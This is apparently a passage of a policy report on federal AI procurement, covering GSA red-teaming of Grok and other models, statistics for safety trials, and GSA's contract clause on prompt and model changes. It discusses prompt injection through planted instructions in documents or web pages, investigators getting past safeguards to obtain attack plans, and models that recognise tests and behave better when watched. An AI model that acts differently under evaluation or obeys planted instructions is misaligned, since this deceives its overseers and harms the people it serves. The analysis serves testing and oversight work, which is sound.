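Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles. She said the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", though she recognised that GSA can't set aside the president's order. Contractors had made similar complaints. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Oracle, argued that nobody can turn "neutral" and "nonpartisan" into technical measures that always stop users from eliciting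 a slanted answer. It also objected that companies can't build to a benchmark the government won't disclose. Anthropic has also acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

Tillipman is right about the June draft, because no contractor can ensure that a model will be neutral on every question, especially when rewording the question can change the result. A narrower duty looks workable. For example, a contract could require the assistant to be judged even-handed on at least 90% of pairs under the agency's own system prompt, and to give real answers to both sides in at least 95%.

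The agency could publish the method and sample questions but keep the actual pairs secret. Some secrecy is justified because a vendor could train a model on similar pairs and end up with one that is balanced mainly on familiar kinds of question. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs in the categories of Anthropic's public test and used them to try to train a model to be more even-handed.

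A threshold like this would also give a vendor a defense when an official complains about a single answer. But the official could still suspend the model unless the agency also agreed to suspend models for bias only after a failed test.

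## Red-team testing before approval

GSA red-teams models before adding them to USAi because an assistant that treats both sides of a debate evenly can still behave badly when someone pressures it. GSA staff reported serious safety failures in Grok while agencies could already buy it.

### Red-teaming, benchmarks and security approval

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Red teaming a language model usually means questioning it to bring out false or harmful answers. The tester adjusts each new attempt based on the model's last answer.

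A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. For example, the testing company Scale AI released DualChem in October 2026, with 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, and the best got about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially harmful.

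If a red team gets one harmful answer from an assistant, even after 2,000 attempts, that proves a weakness exists. It doesn't show how often an ordinary employee would run into the problem. A benchmark can estimate that frequency, but only for requests like the ones it contains. A red team that finds nothing may have lacked time or skill.

A security authorisation covers how a product protects data and systems, not what the model answers, and a product may go on sale before it is authorised. When it announced the Grok deal, GSA (2025) offered agencies an "upgrade path" to subscriptions that meet federal security standards, which suggests that the basic offer didn't yet meet them.

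Majumdar and colleagues think most AI red-teaming is too narrow because it attacks the model and ignores the application and the people around it. A model-level tester of OPM's FWD Chat might try to get GPT-5.6 to write something offensive. A system-level tester would also ask what happens when the tool runs a slightly wrong query and a manager copies the resulting figure into a budget. The second failure is probably more likely in an office. Majumdar and colleagues also warn that red-teaming becomes just for show unless somebody records the problems, fixes them and tests the fixes.

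### GSA's procedure

USAi's three evaluations cover safety, performance and resistance to attack. In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, Zach Whitman, then GSA's chief AI officer, said in August 2025 that GSA approves models by "family", such as Grok 3 and 4 together, if they pass its evaluation sets. The testers take their results to a "safety board" and ask whether the family meets its standards. GSA also wanted to know whether models perform as their makers advertise.

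It isn't clear which body Whitman meant by the safety board. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) describes two candidates. The EDGE Board, a group of senior executives, makes decisions and sets the agency's tolerance for risk. The AI Safety Team assesses individual uses of AI and reports to GSA's leaders. GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, which handles the OneGov deals, has seats on both. Buyers should hear about test results, but these seats also give people who want a deal a say in judging the product.

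GSA has since renamed these bodies, or replaced them with very similar ones. GSA's *SI governance* page, updated in October 2026, lists an SI Governance Board and an SI Oversight Committee. The committee develops a risk scoring guide and handles proposals for new uses.

Approving a model is different from approving a use of it. Before GSA itself uses high-impact AI, its plan requires an impact statement, a test plan covering real-world conditions, and an independent evaluation by the chief AI officer or a delegate. GSA exempts products it is evaluating solely for a purchasing decision. A model can therefore be on sale to every agency before anyone has tested it for a particular agency's intended use.

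David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said in 2025 that users have an obligation to "vet and verify and validate" models, and that GSA's scores give them a baseline, FedScoop reported. A year later, GSA promoted USAi by saying it took care of the testing, according to Bracken. Shive's position is the safer one for an agency to follow.

GSA does appear to repeat some tests. *The Federal Government's AI Amnesia Problem*, a commentary on work by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes reliability tests that USAi runs on competing models over time to judge whether newer versions justify higher prices. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases. According to the commentary, GAO wants four agencies to submit their lessons to a repository at GSA. Failed red-team tests would be among the most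 useful lessons to include.

### No prompt, a normal prompt and a "negative" prompt

Whitman said GSA tests a model with no system prompt to see how it behaves "in a neutral fashion", then with a system prompt, and then with a "negative" one. He didn't define "negative", but he presumably meant instructions that push the model towards bad behaviour.

These invented failure rates show why a tester would want all three:

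| | No prompt | Normal prompt | Negative prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 30% | 2% | 60% |
| Model B | 3% | 2% | 5% |

With the normal prompt, the two models look equally safe. But Model A is safe only while its prompt is well written and intact. An agency that built on the API with a careless prompt would get a much worse assistant from Model A than from Model B. Grok 4 looks like Model A, because a basic prompt made a very large difference in the July 2025 vendor test.

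Testing a model without a system prompt is the best way to see what it learned in training, although text added by the developer or a cloud provider's filters may still affect its answers. GSA was testing models through the Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds, so a useful test record would include which filters were on.

The normal prompt gives the best estimate of how a product will behave, if the tester uses the product's real prompt. The negative prompt indicates how much harm a bad edit could do, such as the one someone made to Grok's prompt in May 2025. A perfect score on the negative prompt isn't necessarily desirable, because a model that resisted all unusual instructions would be hard for agencies to configure.

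### How Grok got into the federal catalogue

The public record on Grok mixes official documents with anonymous accounts. FedScoop's reporters reviewed an xAI service agreement that was on the reseller Carahsoft's website in the summer of 2025 and included the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25" (*Grok for Government appears stalled for now*). In July, the month of Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI announced a government version that agencies could buy through GSA's contract schedule.

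In August, Whitman said that GSA was looking at Grok from a "measurement perspective" and wasn't putting it into operation. USAi opened that month without it, and Carahsoft's federal listing for xAI disappeared, as an archived page documents. The reason it disappeared is less certain. Wired reported that GSA had planned a deal with xAI like those with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that two unnamed sources believed the posts had ended the plan. GSA said only that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

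Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, a summary of Wired's reporting, describes an internal email in which GSA's leaders told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the schedule as soon as possible. According to the summary, Grok 3 and Grok 4 soon appeared in GSA's online store after internal reviews. The email is good evidence of political pressure but doesn't show that GSA skipped its tests.

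GSA announced the 42-cent agreement on September 25, 2025, without mentioning safety testing. The public account of the tests comes from an unnamed GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official said the safety team and data scientists from the chief data officer's office had analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4. They tried to reproduce the reported problems, looked for the cause and tested for systemic bias. The chief data officer's office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

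Two details of this account are worrying. The office that made the decision had also helped with the analysis, and the official didn't mention a board. The deal also covered Grok 4 Fast, a newer and cheaper model that the official didn't list among the models tested, though GSA may have counted it as part of the Grok 4 family.

Grok still wasn't on USAi, so agencies could buy the model but couldn't try it there first.

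Around the turn of the year, Grok produced sexualised images of women and children without consent, which led to investigations in several countries. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) cites the Energy Department's own inventory of AI uses. The department listed both pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment for the Grok pilot at Lawrence Livermore as "in-progress", though staff were already using the tool.

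The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (February 2026) quoted an internal GSA report. According to the report, Grok's failures weren't limited to edge cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Unsafe compliance means doing something harmful because a user asked. "Unguarded" probably means without a protective system prompt or filters.

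The quotation is the firmest evidence in The Wall Street Journal's article about GSA. Unnamed people told the newspaper that a GSA team had circulated the report to top officials, that safety concerns were the main reason for keeping Grok off USAi, and that GSA staff had been told to put xAI's logo on the platform anyway. Anyone with access to the site could see that it displayed the logo but offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

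Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, another summary of press reports, adds that GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, took concerns about Grok to the White House. The president's chief of staff then called xAI, which said it had a separate government platform and was working on safety fixes. This account is weaker evidence than the quoted report because it has been retold at least twice.

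The 2025 approval and the internal report may not contradict each other. If the safety team's guidelines required a system prompt and filters, Grok 4 could have passed with them and failed without them, as Model A did. In that case, GSA's approval depended on guardrails that buyers needed to know about, and the announcement of the deal didn't mention any. GSA's tests may also have become harder by 2026, or xAI may have changed the model. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

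By November 2026, Grok was available on USAi behind the same default Azure filter as OpenAI's models. The filter would address part of the problem described in the internal report, though GSA may not have chosen it with Grok in mind.

The government also uses Grok to answer the public. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that America.gov, a chatbot that GSA runs, launched on September 29, 2026, and uses both Gemini and Grok. It draws on about 29,000 government websites. The chatbot at first answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election, but it began refusing "political questions" while President Trump was still speaking at the launch. Any earlier test of how it handled politics was therefore out of date within hours.

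### GSA's position and its critics

In response, Josh Gruenbaum, who heads the Federal Acquisition Service, told the Journal that GSA evaluates advanced models rigorously and had "followed established procedures" with xAI. GSA also said in 2025 that it applies the same checks to every company, and the unnamed official said the agency was continuously monitoring Grok.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had urged OMB to bar Grok from federal use and said the deal undermined public trust. Branch, who works there, argues in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that agencies can't treat an approval as permanent and must reassess a model when serious new evidence appears. He considers suspending the model during the review ordinary risk management that would need no new law.

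Branch is right that an approval should lapse when the evidence behind it no longer holds. His claim that the government was obliged to suspend Grok everywhere is less convincing. By his own account, OMB's guidance calls for an agency to stop using a system when it can't adequately reduce the risk. An agency that used Grok only to summarise documents, with image generation switched off, could argue that it had removed the risk that caused the scandal, though it would still have needed to test the summaries.

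He also dismisses the objection that other models have flaws, because one vendor's failures don't excuse another's. He is right about blame, but a buyer has to compare models. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported that in November 2026, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacks. An agency that demanded a model nobody could break would probably have nothing to buy. It is more useful to ask whether Grok fails much more often than the alternatives in the configuration the agency will use.

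GSA is the obvious body to answer that. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* called for the release of the safety tests and red-team results behind the decision. GSA shouldn't publish every successful attack, but it could publish which configurations it tested, how many trials it ran, how often each model failed, and which guardrails its approval depends on. These details wouldn't help an attacker much, and they would give agencies better evidence than an unnamed official's assurance.

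### The agreement between CAISI and GSA

On March 18, 2026, CAISI, NIST's centre for testing advanced models, announced a memorandum of understanding with GSA to support testing on USAi. The agencies promised guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). GSA said that CAISI would help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal work, and that the two would write checklists other agencies could use.

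These are the right things to promise. For instance, a checklist requiring testers to record the system prompt and filters would have made the Grok results much easier to interpret. But no guideline or checklist from the agreement seems to have become public by early December 2026, though the partners may have produced tools for internal use.

NIST has been busy with other evaluation work, most of it some distance from office assistants:

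- DualChem came out of a separate partnership between Scale and the centre, which is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that only NIST provides, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, as Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, reported.
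- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft, open for comment until February 22, 2027. Uplift is the help that a model gives people beyond what they could already do.
- On December 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. It will succeed the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guidance, and keeps the headings of govern, map, measure and manage.

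An agency that wants to test a benefits assistant this winter will therefore have to work out many details itself, including how many questions to ask.

### How many trials an approval needs

Suppose the agency's rules forbid the assistant to advise people on appeals. If the assistant breaks this rule at a true rate of *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so 300 clean trials give about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. The agency can estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials.

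A failure rate just under 1% may still be too high. If the assistant gets 10,000 questions a month about appeals, it could give forbidden advice almost 100 times.

The work grows quickly when the agency has several configurations to test. Say it is considering four models, wants to test each under GSA's three prompt conditions, and hasn't decided whether to let the assistant use tools such as a case-file search. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, or 7,200 trials at 300 each. A person who spent one minute judging each answer would need 120 hours. Another model could judge them faster, but if it missed a fifth of the failures, finding none in 300 trials would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.2% instead of 1%.

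Several mistakes are easy to make here:

- **Counting repeats as new trials.** Ten runs each of 30 questions make 300 answers, but if the model tends to treat a question the same way every time, the agency has learned little more than it would from 30 trials. Thirty clean trials allow a true failure rate of up to about 10%.
- **Pooling the results.** With no failures in 7,200 trials, the average rate across the 24 combinations is probably below 0.042%. But one combination could fail 1% of the time while the other 23 never failed, and the average would be the same 0.042%.
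- **Forgetting about luck.** If all 24 combinations really failed 1% of the time, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one got through its 300 trials cleanly. To be 95% confident about all 24 at once, the agency would need about 615 clean trials of each, or 14,760 in total.
- **Rejecting a model for a single failure.** A very good assistant that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. The agency could instead allow one failure and run 473 trials, which gives about the same assurance as 300 clean ones.

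These figures apply to requests drawn from a defined group, such as real questions about appeals. They don't apply to a red team's attempts, because a skilled tester searches for the worst case and learns from each attempt. The agency needs both kinds of test. When a red team finds a new weakness, the agency can write several hundred varied requests that test for it and measure how often the assistant fails.

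### Which results carry over

Few agencies will run 14,760 trials. They can save some of the work by reusing results, if they are careful about which ones.

Red-team failures are more likely than passes to carry over when the same model is used with a different system prompt. If a model produces hateful text with no system prompt, the tendency is in its weights, and every product built on that model has to suppress it. A pass with a good prompt gives little assurance about the same model with a different prompt, especially on refusals and tone. Factual errors, such as a wrong appeal deadline, are likely to persist across prompts unless the assistant can look up the answer.

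Red-team results from an assistant without tools apply only partly to one that has them. A model that writes insults without tools will probably write them with tools too. But an assistant that can open case files can also open the wrong one, or follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a document. Tests with the tools switched off would not reveal those failures, however many trials were run.

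Red-team results for one model may not hold for others in the same family. In the HiddenLayer tests, for example, GPT 5.4 followed its system prompt noticeably more often than GPT 5.2. Smaller and faster versions can differ too, so a pass for Grok 4 is some evidence that Grok 4 Fast will do reasonably well, but not enough to justify skipping its test.

A sensible compromise is to run the full 300 trials on the combination the agency plans to deploy and about 50 on each of the other 23. That comes to about 1,450 trials, a fifth of the original plan. Fifty trials are too few to certify a combination, but they would almost certainly expose one that fails a tenth of the time. The agency would then know which combinations to avoid if it later changed the prompt or switched on a tool.

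### Models that recognise a test

This arithmetic assumes that the assistant will behave the same way in use as it does in the test. That assumption can fail in two ways, which need different remedies.

The first is familiarity with the questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, meaning they do well on those questions but less well on similar ones. Scale therefore keeps DualChem's data private, and NIST does the same with its new evaluation.

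The second problem can occur even with questions that nobody has seen before. Test scenarios often look artificial, for example because they have oddly convenient temptations, invented company names or no surrounding documents. Developers have found models writing in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and a model that detects this may behave more carefully than usual. It may also treat the scenario as fiction and do something it would refuse to do for a real person.

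Suppose an assistant gives forbidden advice in 5% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of the agency's 300 trials, only the other 15 measure its normal behaviour. The chance that all 15 are clean is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. In that case, the agency would see no failures in 300 trials and report a failure rate below 1%, when the real rate is 5%. More trials of the same kind would help only slowly, because the assistant would recognise 19 out of 20 of them.

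Realistic tests are better. An agency can take questions that people have actually sent it, remove the personal details, and put them to the finished application with its real prompt, documents and tools. The plan by CAISI and GSA to test in real federal workflows would help. The condition with no system prompt is harder to disguise as real use, because a bare question is unlike most office use. Its results may therefore be a less reliable guide to how the model behaves outside tests than Whitman's word "neutral" implies.

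If the vendor provides access to the model's written reasoning, testers can also search it for remarks that the scenario may be a test. Such remarks are a good reason to distrust a clean result, but their absence is only mildly reassuring because a cue can change the model's behavior without appearing in its reasoning.

The most direct check is to compare the test results with a sample of real conversations after launch. If the assistant refused 10% of the test questions about appeals but refuses 2% of similar real ones, the agency should reopen the approval. On USAi, each agency has to do this itself. GSA deliberately isolates each agency's usage records, FedScoop reported, so the office that ran the original tests can't see how the assistant behaves at other agencies.

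## When a changed prompt counts as a changed product

An agency's test results apply to the assistant as it was on the day of testing. If the vendor later edits the prompt, whether the agency finds out depends on how its contract defines a change. For new GSA contracts, that now depends largely on one clause. GSA published two drafts of the clause in 2026 before settling the wording.

### Text, components and behaviour

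The strictest way to decide whether an assistant has changed is to compare its prompt stack, word for word, with the previous day's. Software can do this exactly, but the comparison treats a corrected comma the same as a new political instruction. If a template inserts the date, the assistant counts as a different product every day. The comparison also misses a change of model when the prompt stays the same.

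An agency could instead keep a list of components: the model, filters, tools, document sources and the companies that supply them. An official can check such a list without knowing much about language models. HUD's inventory of outside models works roughly this way. This kind of list would show a prompt edit only if it included the prompt with a version number.

Comparing behaviour comes closest to what the agency cares about, because a wrong appeal deadline harms a veteran just as much whether or not the prompt has changed. But someone has to ask the questions and decide how large a difference matters. And unless the vendor offers a preview, the comparison can find only changes that have already reached users.

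By xAI's account, a code update in July 2025 added old instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. xAI noticed the change in behaviour the next morning, after Grok had been posting for hours. A comparison of the finished prompts would have flagged the change at the first request, but a list of models and tools would not have shown it, since xAI said the fault had nothing to do with the underlying model.

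### GSA's clause in three versions

The clause is 552.239-7001 in GSA's acquisition regulation. GSA first circulated a draft in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It released another draft in March and a revision on June 17, then issued the final wording as a class deviation at the end of September. Contracting officers could use that wording at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Adding it to existing contracts is optional, Will reported, so an agency that uses an assistant under an older order may have none of these protections.

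The March column below follows GSA's own text. The June column relies on law firms' accounts, including Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and one by PilieroMazza. The fullest accounts of the final clause are by Will, by the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and by Zava (2026) in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a commentary for private buyers.

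| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | AI capabilities, with disclosure of all AI used to perform the contract | Language models that process government data | Language-model products the government buys, but not contractors' internal tools |
| Notice of harmful changes | Within 7 days of identifying one | Required | Within 7 days of identifying one |
| Notice of other changes | 30 days before changing the disclosed AI systems or service providers | Routine model updates, new providers, FedRAMP changes | None reported, except when a third party retires a model |
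| Subcontractors | Contractor answers for every service provider | Duties depend on a company's role | Duties apply to those that handle government data |
| Documentation | Existing commercial documents, on request | Adds an exception for trade secrets | Documents and test methods on request, plus a record of the system's intermediate steps |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with tools the contractor must provide | Methods secret until the government moves to terminate | Right kept, with "best efforts" to provide tools |
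| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft would have required a consulting firm to disclose that its consultant used ChatGPT to write a report for an agency. The final clause doesn't cover that use unless the contracting officer decides otherwise or the government gets access to the tool. But it now expressly covers document and productivity software with built-in AI if the language model is a material feature. An agency could therefore have rights over the assistant in its word processor, even if it never thought of the software as an AI purchase.

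GSA's rule for subcontractors follows an argument from Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, which makes AI chips and models, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A developer that publishes its model's weights and never sees an agency's questions has no duties under this rule. Anthropic would have duties when it runs Claude for an agency that bought through a reseller, because it processes the agency's data. The reseller, as prime contractor, is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but only has to make "best efforts" to vet the companies beneath it.

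The cap on removal costs is 25% of the order's value, so agencies that bought at promotional prices have little protection. If an agency's order consists only of GSA's 42-cent Grok offer, the cap is about 10 cents. For a $400,000 order, it is $100,000, which might cover retraining staff and rebuilding a few applications.

The right to run tests is more valuable. According to Zava, it applies to the system as deployed and configured for the government's users, so the results reflect the vendor's real prompt, filters and tools. A vendor couldn't satisfy the clause by offering a copy of the model without them. However, changing "must provide" testing tools to "best efforts" weakens the right for any product without an interface that software can query.

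### What is material, and when the seven days start

Under the final clause, a contractor must tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias in the assistant's output, weakens its guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of its answers. For a prompt edit of any length, this duty depends on how the edit affects the assistant's behaviour, so a contractor can rewrite the whole prompt without giving notice if the answers stay as good as before.

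The wording is somewhat circular because it uses "materially" to define a material change. GSA set no numerical threshold for "materially" in the March draft, and none of the accounts of the final clause mentions one. If the share of an assistant's answers that give wrong deadlines rises from 1% to 2%, its errors have doubled, but a vendor could call that a one-point change, well within the normal variation between tests.

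GSA's March draft required notice "within seven (7) calendar days of identifying any AI service change" with one of the harmful effects. The natural reading is that the seven days start only when the contractor knows about both the edit and the harm. Suppose a vendor edits a prompt on January 4, next runs its tests on March 1 and finds that accuracy has fallen. Notice is due on March 8, nine weeks after the edit. If the vendor never runs the tests, it may never identify a change that requires notice.

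The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. This presupposes some testing, but it doesn't require the contractor to test after every edit. GSA could fix this by counting the notice deadline from when the contractor knew or should have known about the harm.

Even a timely notice would come too late for the worst incidents. xAI disabled Grok within hours of noticing its posts in July 2025, but this rule would have given the company a week to tell a government customer. According to Wiley's account, a separate duty requires contractors to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. A harmful edit might count as a violation, but an honest mistake might not, because the contractor only has to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy.

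The final clause seems to have dropped the drafts' requirement for advance notice. In March, GSA proposed that contractors give 30 days' notice before making a planned material change to the AI systems they had disclosed, or before adding or materially changing a service provider. Neither Will nor Zava reports such a rule in the final clause, and Zava stresses that the seven-day notice "is not advance warning". Omission from a summary is weak evidence that the rule is gone, so a contracting officer who wants advance notice should check paragraph (i) of the clause and, if the requirement isn't there, write it into the order.

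The agency still has a right to try a new model before the old one is withdrawn. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to provide both at once for at least 30 days before a major version takes over and 15 days before a minor one. PilieroMazza described the June version of this rule as far less burdensome than before, although the March draft had the same periods and nearly the same wording.

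The rule is weaker when another company controls the model. The contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's retirement notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava is a current example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told programmers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30 and recommended Sonnet 5.5. A reseller that took all five business days would have told its customers on October 7, leaving them 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day trial if the agency already has its test questions. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down the same day, so an agency that relied on them would also have had to rebuild its tests.

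### Five changes to a benefits assistant

Suppose a vendor supplies a benefits assistant under a contract with the final clause, and adds "Keep answers short and upbeat" to its prompt. The vendor must give notice if the answers start to leave out the exception for late appeals, because the assistant then performs worse, but not if they only get shorter. The vendor makes the first judgment, and will probably not test an edit that it considers a matter of style. That could be a mistake, as two of the three instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts concerned the bot's manner. The agency would most likely learn of the omission from a complaint or by rerunning its own questions.

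A vendor might also tell the assistant to treat certain news organisations as biased, much as xAI did in the July 2025 edit that it published. If the vendor sincerely believes that this makes the answers less biased, it will see nothing to report. Notice is due if bias has materially increased or truthfulness has fallen, but the vendor and the government would dispute whether either has happened. Notice probably isn't due if the assistant cites fewer newspapers and its answers are equally accurate, but it clearly is due if the assistant starts to reject correct reports about a change in benefit rates. The government can run its own benchmark on the live product. It can also suspend use at any time, so the contracting officer's view would probably prevail in practice.

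The agency could also look at which sources the assistant used. Zava writes that paragraph (f) of the clause entitles the agency to a summary of the retrieval sources, intermediate actions and model choices that the system records. If one newspaper suddenly disappeared from those records, the agency would have a good reason to ask for the prompt.

Third, the vendor replaces the model and keeps the product's name. The agency should get to try the new model beforehand, so it would normally learn of the switch when the vendor offers the trial. The vendor decides whether the version is major or minor, and version numbers are a poor guide. GPT 5.4 sounds like a minor update to GPT 5.2, but it was clearly better at following its system prompt in the HiddenLayer tests. The seven-day notice would not have applied to an improvement like that. If a vendor switched models without telling the agency,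 the record of model choices should show it, provided the system keeps one. If the system can't keep such a record when the government awards the contract, the vendor may develop that capability later on a best-effort basis and offer something else in the meantime.

Among these cases, the clause's biggest gap is its treatment of a new web-search tool. Most people would consider an assistant that can search the web a different product from one that can't. But adding search doesn't replace the model, so the trial period doesn't apply, and the vendor will regard the tool as an improvement. The vendor has to give notice only if the change weakens the guardrails or makes answers worse. It might well do so, because web pages can contain planted instructions, but the vendor would have to test for this to find out. Users would probably notice the new tool before any official did, because they would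 see links in the answers.

Finally, a vendor might discover that users can get the assistant to give dangerous medical advice, and tell it to refuse all medical questions. The clause lets the vendor do this at once, whereas requiring 30 days' warning would leave the fault in place for a month. This is the best argument for notice after the fact. A stronger guardrail doesn't in itself require notice. But people also ask a benefits assistant which medical conditions qualify for disability payments. If it now refuses to answer, its performance has degraded, and the vendor must report that within seven days of identifying it. A vendor that checks only whether the dangerous answers have stopped could miss this.

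### The rules in M-25-22 and FedRAMP

OMB's purchasing memo, M-25-22, takes the component approach by asking agencies to write contracts that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI enhancements, features or components. GSA drafted its clause under that memo, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), but the clause uses a test of behaviour and requires notice after the change. An agency can use both. A term based on the memo would cover the web-search tool, which the GSA clause largely misses, and the GSA clause covers harmful prompt edits that add no feature.

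FedRAMP's rules concern changes that are likely to affect the security or privacy of a cloud service. Under the notification process it introduced in 2025, companies can make routine changes such as software patches without telling anyone. They report adjustments to existing features within ten business days of finishing them, and must give notice before and after a change that transforms the service. The company decides how to categorize each change. FedRAMP has since rewritten its rulebook, so these deadlines may differ for products certified under the 2026 rules.

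For the five changes above, the three sets of rules would probably work out like this:

| Change | GSA clause | Contract term based on M-25-22 | FedRAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line on tone | Only if answers get worse | No notice | No notice |
| Distrust of certain sources | Only if bias or truthfulness gets worse | Probably no notice | No notice |
| Replaced model | Trial beforehand, and notice if it is worse | Notice beforehand | Probably notice afterwards |
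| Web-search tool | Only if guardrails or answers get worse | Notice beforehand | Probably notice, since questions go to an outside service |
| Urgent safety fix | Only if it degrades performance | No notice | Notice only if it affects security |

If a vendor edits a prompt in a way that changes what the assistant tells people but adds no feature and creates no security risk, the agency learns of the edit only through the GSA clause, and only if the vendor looks for harm and finds it.

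### Objections from industry

The main practical objection is that AI products change too often for anyone to report every change. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), an analysis of the March draft, warned that small businesses building on a frequently updated commercial AI platform might struggle to keep up with the notices. A small integrator may not hear about the updates. BSA, the software trade group, asked GSA to limit the clause mostly to companies that develop models, saying that service providers would probably be unable to comply.

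The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, wanted a phased start and said that obligations passed down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable (PSC, 2026). Palantir, a data-analysis company with large federal contracts, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA told contractors in its notice on the March draft that it would consider comments but not formally respond to them (GSA, 2026), so its responses must be inferred mostly from the changes it made. It kept service providers in the clause but tied subcontractors' duties to government data. It gave contractors a lighter duty when a third party retires a model, and capped their liability. It didn't withdraw the rule, and the final wording became mandatory three weeks after GSA issued it. A spokesperson told Will that GSA was reducing duplicative burdens and making the terms more workable for commercial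 companies. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw "many improvements" but said that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

The objection about frequent updates is a good reason not to require a formal letter for every edit. GSA's answer, to require notice only of harmful changes, greatly reduces the paperwork, but it also removes most of the information agencies would receive. An agency can't question a vendor's judgment that an edit was harmless if it never learns about the edit. Software teams already keep histories of their code, so recording an edit takes a developer almost no time, and vendors could share a log of edits instead of writing letters.

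### Version logs, frozen versions and retesting

A useful version log would record each change with its exact time, the layer of the prompt stack, a fingerprint of the new text, the model's full name, the active tools and filters, the reason for the change and any tests the vendor ran. The audit trail in GSA's clause covers some of this, such as the choice of model, but the accounts of it don't mention prompt versions, so an agency should ask for those separately. If the vendor considers the text a trade secret, the log can hold the fingerprint and the agency can read the text under a confidentiality agreement.

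A log of prompt changes helps an agency investigate a suspected problem. If complaints about appeals begin on a Tuesday and the log shows a new prompt on Monday evening, the agency knows where to look. The log can't show whether an edit was harmful, and an integrator's log won't cover the developer's own layer. For that layer, the integrator could at least record the developer's public announcements and the assistant's answers to a few standard questions each day.

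An integrator can freeze an assistant at one version, but only until the developer retires the model. Developers often sell access to a dated copy of a model, and the integrator can keep its own prompt, tools and filters unchanged too. This suits an assistant that tells people when they can appeal, because the agency's test results stay relevant for longer. The retiring copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had September 29, 2025 in its full name, so it was available for about 14 months. OpenAI's current deal with GSA runs for 27 months, so an agency should expect to replace a frozen model at least once in that time.

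Freezing an assistant also preserves its faults. Attackers develop new methods that the old model wasn't trained to resist, and a benefits manual frozen in January will be wrong when the rates change in July. It makes more sense to freeze the model and the prompt but allow updates to the documents. The contract should also allow urgent safety fixes, with notice within a day and the option of returning to the old version once the danger has passed.

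Since most agencies will accept some changes, they need to decide which ones require new tests. The text, component and behaviour comparisons work well together here:

- Any change in the text, other than data such as the date, produces a log entry and an automatic run of about 50 questions.
- A new model, tool, filter or document source requires notice beforehand and a full run of 300 questions on each important rule.
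- A clear drop in the results, or a cluster of complaints, leads to a full run even if the log shows no change. The vendor then has to explain the drop or restore the previous version.

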